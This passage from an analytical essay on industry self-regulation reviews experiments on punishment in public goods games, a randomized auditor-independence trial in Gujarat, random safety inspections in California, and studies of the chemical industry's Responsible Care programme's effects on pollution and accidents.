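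Punishment can also leave a group worse off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,100 people who played the game online under 360 sets of conditions, which varied 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered their efficiency score from 0.71 to 0.63. The score is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes fully. In a second wave, with more groups per condition, punishment lowered the score less, from 0.72 to 0.68. These are averages, and the effect on efficiency ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

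Communication mattered most. Punishment worked better when players could use a chat window, and longer games helped only if they could. The cost of punishing and the size of the penalty made almost no difference to the statistical model's predictions, though Alsobay and colleagues warn that the model may have missed an effect. Members of a trade association talk constantly and meet for decades, so this evidence suggests they are well placed to use penalties. The fall in efficiency is also less worrying for the public than for the players. If contributions stand for safety precautions, neighbours benefit from them even when members lose money on enforcement, provided the members don't leave. But the effect of a particular club's penalties is probably hard to predict. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of new games, and none did better than the model.

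Firms also differ from students in that they are rivals. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) had 80 people play a strongly competitive version of the game. Contributions fell steadily even though players could punish each other, because they used punishment to improve their own rank and earnings instead of to discipline free riders. Companies that compete for the same customers have a similar motive, which is a reason to have a club's staff or an independent panel impose penalties, rather than its members.

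A shared reputation is a kind of collective punishment. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, tested penalties imposed on a whole group because one member had free-ridden. These penalties were ineffective overall, and when players could also punish one another, cooperation was lower under collective penalties than under individual ones. Most players thought collective penalties were unfair. These results fit the outcome of the ten-firm game.

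### Choosing a group that punishes

Companies can leave a self-regulatory club, an option Fehr and Gächter's players did not have. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment that let players choose between groups, and Gürerk (2007) describes it in detail in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. The 84 players formed seven populations of 12 and played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could do neither. Each punishment token cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3.

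Only 36.9% of players chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than players in the other group, 12.7 units out of 20 against 7.3, but earned less, 38.1 units against 44.4, because they spent so much on punishment. But from the fifth round, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group. By the last round, 92.9% of players had chosen the group with sanctions, and its members were contributing 19.4 units on average.

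This was started by a small minority, at least 15.5% of the players, who contributed heavily and punished those who didn't, even at a loss to themselves. Most newcomers then adopted the group's habits. When players moved from the group without sanctions to the one with them, 80.3% raised their contributions, and 27.1% went from giving nothing to giving everything. In later experiments, Gürerk found that a group that could only reward its members did poorly, and that players were less reluctant to join a punishing group if they first saw how earlier ones had fared.

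Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 players in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all the criteria they had set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9% of players ended up in the group with sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group did not earn significantly more than the other players. The early losses recurred in every city, but the initial reluctance to join the group with sanctions did not, since more than half of the players in each city chose it in the first round.

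The experiment suggests that strict rules need not drive members away from a new club for good. A few committed firms may be able to bear the early costs until others see that members do better. But this would be much harder in a hazardous industry than it was in the experiment, where players benefited only from contributions within their own group and free riders who stayed outside could not exploit the members.

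Suppose instead that all 12 players shared the benefits, as firms share a reputation. If everyone belonged to the group with sanctions and contributed fully, each would earn 52 units a round. A player who left and contributed nothing would earn 40 in the actual experiment but about 69 if the benefits were shared. Leaving would then be the most profitable choice, and members could not punish those who left. The experiment therefore fits a forest label that buyers demand better than it fits a chemical association whose reputation also protects non-members.

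### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Penalties work only as well as the information they are based on is accurate. In most industries, companies hire and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of an alternative, conducted with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

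Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, although doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The trial covered 473 plants, mostly small or medium-sized textile factories. About half kept the existing system, and the others got a new one with four parts:

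1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
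4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Duflo and colleagues combined these changes because, without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. With rechecks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

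Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but rechecks that the auditors did not know about found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

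About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. The fall was concentrated in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

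The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from accurate reports. A club that copied the audits but never acted on them would probably not get the same result.

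The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors and recheckers might eventually learn to collude.

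The basic lesson about incentives seems likely to apply to large firms too, because bigger clients are even more valuable to keep. It is relevant to outside certification in the chemical industry and to the auditor's role before the mine-waste dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed in 2019. Some details would have to change. A newly assigned auditor might need months to understand a refinery, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years where learning about a client is expensive. It is also harder to recheck an auditor's judgment of whether managers listen to engineers, which no instrument can measure.

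If a club paid auditors from its members' dues, no single member could buy a good report, but members as a group would still prefer good reports, especially if the club published them. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and the regulator received the results, and neither stood to lose if a plant looked bad. A club is therefore safest letting a body outside the industry choose the auditors and commission the rechecks, even if the industry pays for them.

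### Random safety inspections

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

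A larger study by the same team found a smaller effect at first. It used a lottery that the federal safety agency ran to select workplaces for inspection from 13,251 with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year they were selected and the next three. The result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). About 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, which implies a reduction of about 4% for those workplaces, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

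Even that may be too low, because the agency also inspected 24% of the unselected workplaces within the following three years. Dividing the 3% by the gap between the two inspection rates, the instrumental-variable formula, gives about 5%, but this correction is rough because the inspections of unselected workplaces generally came later. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.4 over five years, or 9%. The studies find that inspections help, but the size of the effect depends on the period and the method.

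These results only partly apply to a club of large companies. The California firms had a single plant each, as Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) notes, while a large company may already employ more safety specialists than its club does. The inspectors worked for a government that could fine the firms, so the studies do not show what a visit from peers without that power would achieve. The studies also measured injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. However, the lottery may understate the overall effect of inspections. Every workplace in it faced some chance of a visit, so the comparison leaves out any precautions that firms took because an inspector might come.

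Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A club that visits all its members at the same rate gives up some of this benefit. But catastrophes are too rare to target in the same way, so a club would have to use their precursors to decide which members to visit.

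## Responsible Care and pollution: members compared with non-members

In the 1990s, Responsible Care had almost none of the features that worked in these experiments. The club did not fine members, inspect their plants or require outside audits. US law required both members and their competitors to report their toxic releases, so researchers can compare the two groups over more than a decade.

### The programme in the 1990s

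Responsible Care started in Canada in the mid-1980s (Gunningham, *Policing Pollution*, 1994). The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The association wanted to repair the industry's reputation after Bhopal and to prevent new laws. Lenox notes that it argued self-regulation could cut pollution more cheaply than government regulation. Gunningham found that the association first ran the programme from its public relations department and moved it only when it became clear that this was doing damage.

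The rules consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes. The principles were broad promises, such as telling officials and the public promptly about hazards and helping to resolve problems caused by old waste. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, emergency planning with local communities, and "product stewardship", which meant looking after chemicals throughout their life. A company had to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but it set its own targets for results.

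Each year a company graded its own progress on the codes and sent the grades, signed by its chief executive, to the association. According to an association publication, companies "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they reported continued progress. The association's official policy was to expel any company that persistently broke the rules, but it never did so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". From 1996 a company could volunteer for a peer review of its management systems. These reviews did not cover a plant's emissions or identify breaches of the law, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). The association abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000, according to *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by a former panel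 member.

Many of the people Gunningham interviewed outside the industry doubted that a lobbying organisation could run such a programme. The association was also fighting new environmental rules, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency said publicly that it would struggle to do both. Gunningham also thought that perhaps most chemical employees, including middle managers, had barely heard of Responsible Care. These are impressions, gathered mainly in Australia, but they suggest why a chief executive's signature might change little at a plant.

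### Measuring a plant against its peers

King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, the government's public record of toxic releases. The inventory does not list a plant's output, so they measured size by number of employees, which they took from a business directory. They matched 3,606 of the 4,221 plants to the directory. These plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

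Simply adding up the pounds released would be misleading, because the inventory covers both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how large a spill has to be before the law requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. For each narrow sector and each year, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score, which they call its relative emissions, is the gap between its actual and predicted releases:

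$$E_{it}=\sum_c w_c\,e_{cit}\qquad E^*_{it}=\alpha_{jt}+\beta_{1jt}s_{it}+\beta_{2jt}s_{it}^2\qquad RE_{it}=\frac{E_{it}-E^*_{it}}{\sigma_{jt}}$$

Here $e_{cit}$ is the pounds of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ released in year $t$, $w_c$ is the chemical's toxicity weight, and $s_{it}$ is the plant's size. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are specific to sector $j$ in that year, and $\sigma_{jt}$ is the standard deviation of the sector's gaps.

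Suppose a plant releases 10,000 pounds of a chemical with a threshold of 100 pounds and 500,000 pounds of one with a threshold of 5,000. Each contributes 100 units, for a total of 200. If plants of its size and sector normally release 150 units and the standard deviation is 100, the plant's score is +0.5, which is worse than average. The next year the plant cuts its releases by 10%, to 180 units, but the normal level falls to 120, so its score worsens to +0.6. Members could therefore become cleaner every year and still get worse scores on this measure.

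A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by their size.

### Who joined and how fast they improved

Large companies, companies that mainly made chemicals and companies with well-known names were more likely to belong. King and Lenox surveyed business students to measure how well known each name was. Members also had worse scores than non-members and worked in dirtier sectors, and the sector mattered more. The estimates for 1990 imply that an average firm had about a 3% chance of belonging. The chance was about 5% for an otherwise average firm whose score was one standard deviation worse, and about 9% for one whose sectors were one standard deviation dirtier. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

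From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. King and Lenox found a difference of 0.045 a year when they compared firms and 0.021 when they compared plants. Both differences are statistically significant but small, since the standard deviation of the yearly change in a firm's score was about 0.4.

Much of the gap between members and non-members comes from an adjustment for how dirty firms were to begin with. Dirty firms generally improved faster than clean ones, so members, which started dirtier, should have improved faster than non-members. Without any adjustments, King and Lenox's correlations imply that members fell behind by only about 0.006 a year, which means they improved about as fast as non-members.

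The adjustment may also be too large. An accidental release can make a firm look like a heavy polluter one year, and the firm can then improve the next year without doing anything. Members were mostly big companies with many plants, so a single accident would affect their averages less, and they would see less of this automatic improvement.

When King and Lenox compared each firm or plant only with its own record, the differences were no longer significant. But this test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

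King and Lenox also examined whether the industry as a whole improved faster after Responsible Care began. This analysis resembles difference-in-differences. It uses the yearly percentage fall in toxicity-weighted releases, and counts companies that already belonged to the trade association before 1990 as members. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly outside the club:

| Comparison | Change in non-members' yearly improvement (percentage points) | Change in members' yearly improvement (percentage points) |
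|---|---|---|
| Between firms | +11 | +2 |
| Each firm with its own record | +12 | +1 |
| Between plants | +13 | +6 |
| Each plant with its own record | +19 | +11 |

The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in every row. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster after 1990 than before. The figures for firms fit that conclusion, but the figures for plants suggest that members did improve faster after 1990, though their improvement sped up less than non-members' did. The baseline is also short, covering only 1987 to 1989, the first three years of the inventory. Over the whole decade, the industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half.

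### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used instrumental variables to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. An earlier working version covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms over the same years.

They used two sets of instruments. For firms with several plants, they predicted membership from conditions at the firm's other plants, such as how much of their pollution came under strict federal rules and what kinds of neighbourhoods they were in. For the full sample, which included single-plant firms, they used whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry. A firm that had joined the association for its lobbying or advice had a reason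 to stay when the codes became compulsory.

The published study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by 4% a year across all plants, so this is equivalent to losing about four years of progress. The estimated increase in pollution intensity, which adjusts for a plant's size, was almost as large, at 15.1%, so growth at members' plants does not seem to explain the result.

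The working version gave a much weaker result. Without instrumental variables, air pollution per employee was about a quarter higher at members' plants than at similar plants outside the club. With them, the difference was about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 12% higher. When the researchers let the effect vary over time, they found increases of 7% to 9% in some periods, but these were significant only at the 10% level.

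Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used similar data in both versions, but found no clear effect in one and a large harmful effect in the other. They did not find in either version that membership reduced pollution on average, so the lack of a benefit is much better supported than the estimated 15.9% increase in pollution.

The working version also shows that the effect depended on how dirty a plant already was. Cleaner plants did worst relative to similar plants outside the club. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that the owners of cleaner member plants may have treated membership as a substitute for further effort, while dirtier plants may have learned from other members or come under pressure from them. Plant size and local poverty made no clear difference. When the researchers estimated the effect for each plant in each year, about a third of the estimates for members' plants showed a significant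 increase in pollution and only about 1% showed a significant reduction.

This pattern may help explain a surprising figure in the same paper. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and by 2.6% among non-members. That average depends heavily on the dirtiest plants, but the statistical model uses logarithms, so a 10% change has the same weight at any plant. Both results could be true if members' dirtiest plants made deep cuts while many of their cleaner ones fell behind. Members' total pollution could then have fallen sharply even though their typical plant did no better than it would have outside the club.

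### How far to trust the estimates

Both studies may compare plants that are not alike. King and Lenox point out that even a narrow sector can include different kinds of plants, and that a highly automated plant looks dirty for its size if size is measured by the number of employees. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried total pollution instead of pollution per employee, and again found no evidence of a reduction.

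King and Lenox's data on size also have a weakness. They had employee numbers only for 1996 and estimated earlier numbers from the change in production that plants reported each year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider those reports unreliable, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The choice of toxicity weights is a smaller worry, because King and Lenox's findings did not change when they repeated the analysis with weights from Purdue University that were only loosely related to their own.

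Differences in reporting are harder to correct for. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have recorded their releases more carefully than non-members. Comparing each plant with its own record solves this problem only if members were equally careful every year. If joining the club led a company to look harder for leaks, its reported pollution would rise even if its actual pollution did not. Neither study can rule this out, and it could account for part of the 15.9%.

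The instruments are also open to doubt. In the working version, the strongest was whether a firm had been a member the year before, which raised a plant's predicted chance of belonging from about 2% to 91%. But any unrecorded attitude to pollution that led a firm to join last year probably still affects its pollution this year. Membership of the association before Responsible Care is a safer choice, though firms that joined an industry lobby in the 1980s may have treated pollution differently from other firms. The instruments passed the researchers' statistical tests, but such tests can miss a flaw that the instruments share.

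The explanation most favorable to the club is that its benefits spilled over to non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew public attention to firms outside the club. Under the codes, members were also supposed to check their suppliers' and customers' environmental performance and train them where necessary. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reply that useful lessons would probably spread more easily among members. That is a good objection to spillovers of technology, but not of public pressure, which could well fall more heavily on non-members.

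Government rules also covered a growing share of Responsible Care's original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Non-members increasingly had to do the same things as members, which would narrow any advantage members had but would not explain why members did worse.

Even if members improved more slowly, the club may not have caused harm. It would have if members made less effort once the club's name protected them. But they may already have made the easiest cuts, although this is less convincing for firms that were dirtier than their peers, unless they only looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. Pollution prevention was also only one of the six codes, and managers may have given priority to preventing accidents, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note.

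### Better results elsewhere and the industry's reply

Studies of the ISO 14001 environmental standard have been more encouraging. *Is a Voluntary Approach an Effective Environmental Policy Instrument?* reports that certification helped plants reduce their solid waste, wastewater and use of natural resources, and that environmental regulation did not weaken the effect. Most earlier research had measured the toxicity of emissions, as King and Lenox did, so some voluntary programmes may bring improvements that such measures miss. But ISO 14001 involves outside audits, so its results are weak evidence about a club whose members graded themselves.

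A plant can also belong to several programmes at once. In *Evaluation of Voluntary Management Plans for Toxic Air Pollutants in Japan*, Onuma, Miyamoto and Managi (2012) studied plans run by industry associations and controlled for ISO 14001 certification to avoid attributing its effect to the plans. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger do not list ISO 14001 among their controls. If certification reduces pollution and Responsible Care's members were more likely to have it, their estimates are biased in Responsible Care's favour.

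The chemical industry has mostly defended the programme with totals for its members. Gunningham cites the US association's claim that members cut emissions by over 29% in the five years to 1993, a figure based on their own reports. Non-members were also cutting emissions, so the figure does not show what the club achieved. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) also lacks a comparison with non-members. It lists a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants. The number of plants reporting hazardous air pollutants rose by 14%, so the average per reporting plant fell by about 11%.

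Lenox called the research "a black eye for the chemical industry" in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, did not dispute the findings in the remarks the newspaper quoted. He pointed to praise for the programme at that year's UN summit in Johannesburg, and wrote that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped to improve Responsible Care. From 2005, the association also required outside certification of members' management systems, which had been missing throughout the 1990s.

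## Responsible Care after outside certification, and its effect on accidents

By 2002 the six codes were losing their value to the companies that followed them. The law now required every chemical company to do most of the same things. Vidovic and colleagues explain that members who had adopted all the practices had nothing further to aim for. Outside groups stopped supporting the programme, and some companies began to distance themselves from it.

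Voluntary peer review had not made members noticeably more open either. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

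Andrew King gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for the changes to Responsible Care. In his account for the Tuck School of Business, the industry at first resisted their findings, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and the loss of support would probably have forced some change anyway. But the new design includes what he and Lenox had said was missing. The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that no company wanted another audit, though most members believed certification would improve performance.

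### What the auditors check

The association approved mandatory certification in June 2002 and replaced the codes with the Responsible Care Management System. Under this system, a company sets goals, plans how to reach them, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. A company that also needs ISO 14001 certification can use a combined version, RC14001, with one audit for both. Members had to pass their first audit between 2005 and the end of 2007, and must renew their certification every three years.

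Auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of plants to check that the management system exists and that the company can show progress. The standard sets no limit on emissions or accidents, so a plant with high emissions can pass if its procedures for setting and reviewing goals are in order.

Members hire the auditors, choosing from firms that meet the association's criteria. A national standards body monitors these firms, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*. This is clearly better than letting companies grade themselves, but companies still pay their own auditors, an arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat.

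The visits are also infrequent. DNV's *RC14001 & RCMS*, a guide from a certification company, says the basic version requires an audit only every three years. Under a certifier's rulebook, *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements RC 14001 RCMS*, a member that declines interim audits gets only a statement that its system conformed on the day of issue. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists more than 2,000 audits at members' plants since 2004. The association says nearly 1,200 plants are covered, so the average plant has had roughly one audit every 13 years.

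A member that fails faces the disciplinary system King describes and could, in principle, lose its membership. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules, but the evidence for this dates from 2000.

### Certification and pollution

Vidovic and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether certification reduced toxic air emissions. They compared members' plants before and after 2005 with other chemical plants over the same years. Their estimate changed a good deal between the first draft and the published paper:

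| Version | Plants | Effect in pounds per plant per year (standard error) | Effect in percentage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 draft | 4,169 | −48,739 (11,457) | −1%, not significant |
| December 2013 draft | 935 | −27,585 (15,254) | +5%, not significant |
| Published 2019 | 821 | No discernible average effect | No discernible average effect |

The first draft concluded that certification had reduced pollution. For the second, the researchers kept only plants whose owners had more than one, and dropped plants that moved between members and non-members or stopped reporting. The estimated reduction in pounds of pollution became smaller and was significant only at the 10% level. In the published version, Vidovic and colleagues found no average effect in a variety of models.

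Members' largest polluters seem to have made deep cuts after 2005, while their typical plant did no better than its competitors, much as in the 1990s. In the December draft, average emissions in pounds fell by about 37% at members' plants after 2005 and by about 18% at the others. On a logarithmic scale, which gives a small plant as much weight as a large one, the fall was about 46% for members and 50% for non-members. These are raw averages, so the cuts may have had nothing to do with certification.

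The timing of the drop in emissions also leaves its cause unclear. Relative to non-members, certified plants emitted about a fifth less in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005. Certification may take years to work, or the recession may have reduced members' production more than non-members'.

Instrumental variables were little help. One model in the December draft estimated that certification cut emissions by 7.1 million pounds per plant in 2005. That is impossible, because members' plants released only about 162,000 pounds a year on average, and the instruments were probably weak.

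The design may also hide a real effect. It counts every plant of a certified company as treated from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to pass and auditors saw only some of the plants. Companies also knew from 2002 that certification was coming and could have started preparing early. The researchers had no membership lists for 2002 to 2004, and Li and colleagues report that the association refused repeated requests for membership data. Companies that left instead of facing an audit are therefore missing from the treated group. If certification improved the club by driving out its worst members, these studies would not detect that improvement.

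### Accidents before certification

The main evidence that Responsible Care made plants safer comes from the years before outside certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents that chemical plants reported to the federal safety agency between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had more accidents (1.59 a year per 100 plants) than other plants (1.12). A safety benefit appears only after adjusting for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

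Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules would force it to cut anyway. For a company with a high share, following the club's pollution code cost little extra, so the good publicity could be reason enough to join. They assume that this share does not affect accidents directly, because equipment that traps fumes doesn't prevent falls or explosions. That is reasonable, but the share also reflects which chemicals a company handles, and some are more dangerous to work with than others.

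The model estimates that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants outside the club, instead of 1.32. This reduction of 2.99, or 69%, is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents, 0.60 per 100 plants, is not significant.

There are two reasons to distrust the size of the effect. The model estimates that, without the club, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, which seems implausible because it is nearly four times the rate non-members actually had. It also estimates that members would have had 6.70 accidents involving process failures or breaches of rules related to the codes per 100 plants. The second estimate cannot be higher than the first, because it covers only a subset of all accidents.

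The matching estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents is easier to believe. It implies a reduction of about 29% when added to members' actual accident rate. The estimate could still reflect unrecorded differences between the companies.

### Accidents after certification

Li and colleagues studied 1,460 plants owned by 956 companies from 1995 to 2010. Those plants had only 150 reportable accidents in 16 years, and their frequency barely changed when certification arrived:

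| | Accidents a year, 1995–2004 | Accidents a year, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members (445 plants) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-members (1,015 plants) | 5.9 | 6.0 |

With controls for each plant, each year and past government enforcement, the estimated effect of certification is 0.09 more accidents a year per 100 plants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged about 0.8 accidents a year per 100 plants, so certification could have done anything from preventing half of their accidents to increasing them by three-quarters. The estimated benefit was significant in one year, 2009, when members had no accidents. But they also had none in 2004, before certification began.

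The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), uses a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and also looks at how severe accidents were. It again finds no significant effect. The estimates for injuries and hospitalisations in its supplement (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) suggest a benefit, but their standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates.

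Government enforcement looks more effective in the 2014 data. Each inspection two to five years earlier was associated with 0.63 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. Some of this difference would probably appear even if inspections had no effect, because accidents trigger inspections, and a plant that has just had a rare accident is unlikely to have another soon.

The supplement also casts doubt on the earlier finding. Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to their own newer data. Membership was associated with more accidents from 1995 to 2004, though not significantly, and with fewer from 2005 to 2010, a result significant at the 10% level. Taken at face value, this would suggest that the club became protective only after certification, the opposite of their 2014 proposal that its early benefits had faded or that non-members had caught up.

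Taking either pattern at face value would be unwise, because the instrument's relationship to joining differed between the two datasets. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, companies with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. In the supplement's rerun, they were somewhat less likely to join before 2005, and afterwards there was no clear relationship. If companies joined for the reason Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe, that reason did not hold for long.

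### Why accidents and pollution might differ

The same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents and increased pollution in the years up to 2001. They attribute the difference to companies' incentives. An accident raises a company's insurance and legal costs, and preventing one may only require managers to be more attentive. Workers have a strong reason to cooperate because they are the most likely victims. Cutting emissions often requires expensive equipment, while much of the benefit goes to the neighbours, and some of the chemicals had no legal limits.

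Members and non-members both have to pay for their accidents, so self-interest explains why chemical companies in general try to prevent them, but not why members would prevent more. It could explain that only if managers were overlooking precautions that would pay for themselves and the club made them notice. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that chief executives had to sign their company's yearly report and came under pressure from other chief executives at regional meetings. They also cite the federal investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which blamed cost-cutting and a failure to invest by senior managers. The explanation is therefore plausible, but neither accident study measured how much attention managers gave to safety.

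Differences in reporting could produce the same contrast even if members and non-members behaved alike. Members may have recorded their emissions more carefully than non-members, whereas a death or three hospitalisations leave much less room for interpretation.

In the raw data, members look worse than non-members on both measures, and correcting for which companies joined reverses the result only for accidents. The two studies used different instrumental variables for this correction, so they may measure the club's effect on different companies.

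In 2014 Li and colleagues suggested that certification helps where a programme is failing, as with pollution, and adds nothing where it already works, as with accidents. That conclusion relied on the first draft of the pollution study, which found a benefit that disappeared in the published version. A modest early reduction in accidents remains possible, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for a reduction in pollution. For the years after 2005, the studies found no clear average effect on either accidents or pollution, so there is no difference between the two to explain.

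### The association's own figures

These evaluations stop at 2010, two years before the association approved a new process safety code. The latest evidence comes from the association and covers only its members. Its 2026 safety figures show that since 2017 the most serious class of process safety events has fallen by 24%, and the injury and illness rate has fallen by 26% for employees and 11% for contractors. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017.

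Without figures for similar companies outside the club, none of this shows what membership achieved. The totals can also hide setbacks. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* (2025) reported that distribution incidents had fallen by 35% since 2017, but the next year's edition reported a fall of only 26%. If the association counted incidents the same way both times, they rose by about 14% between the two editions.

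The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) describes members as three times safer than the chemical business overall, based on injury rates. Li and colleagues found that serious accidents were slightly more frequent at members' plants than at non-members', at 0.81 a year per 100 plants against 0.64. Both could be true, because members' plants tend to be larger, and a large plant can have more accidents even with a low injury rate per worker. The council's comparison also doesn't account for what members were like before they joined, or for the different kinds of work that chemical companies do.

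## Forest certification: satellite and field studies of industry-run and NGO-backed labels

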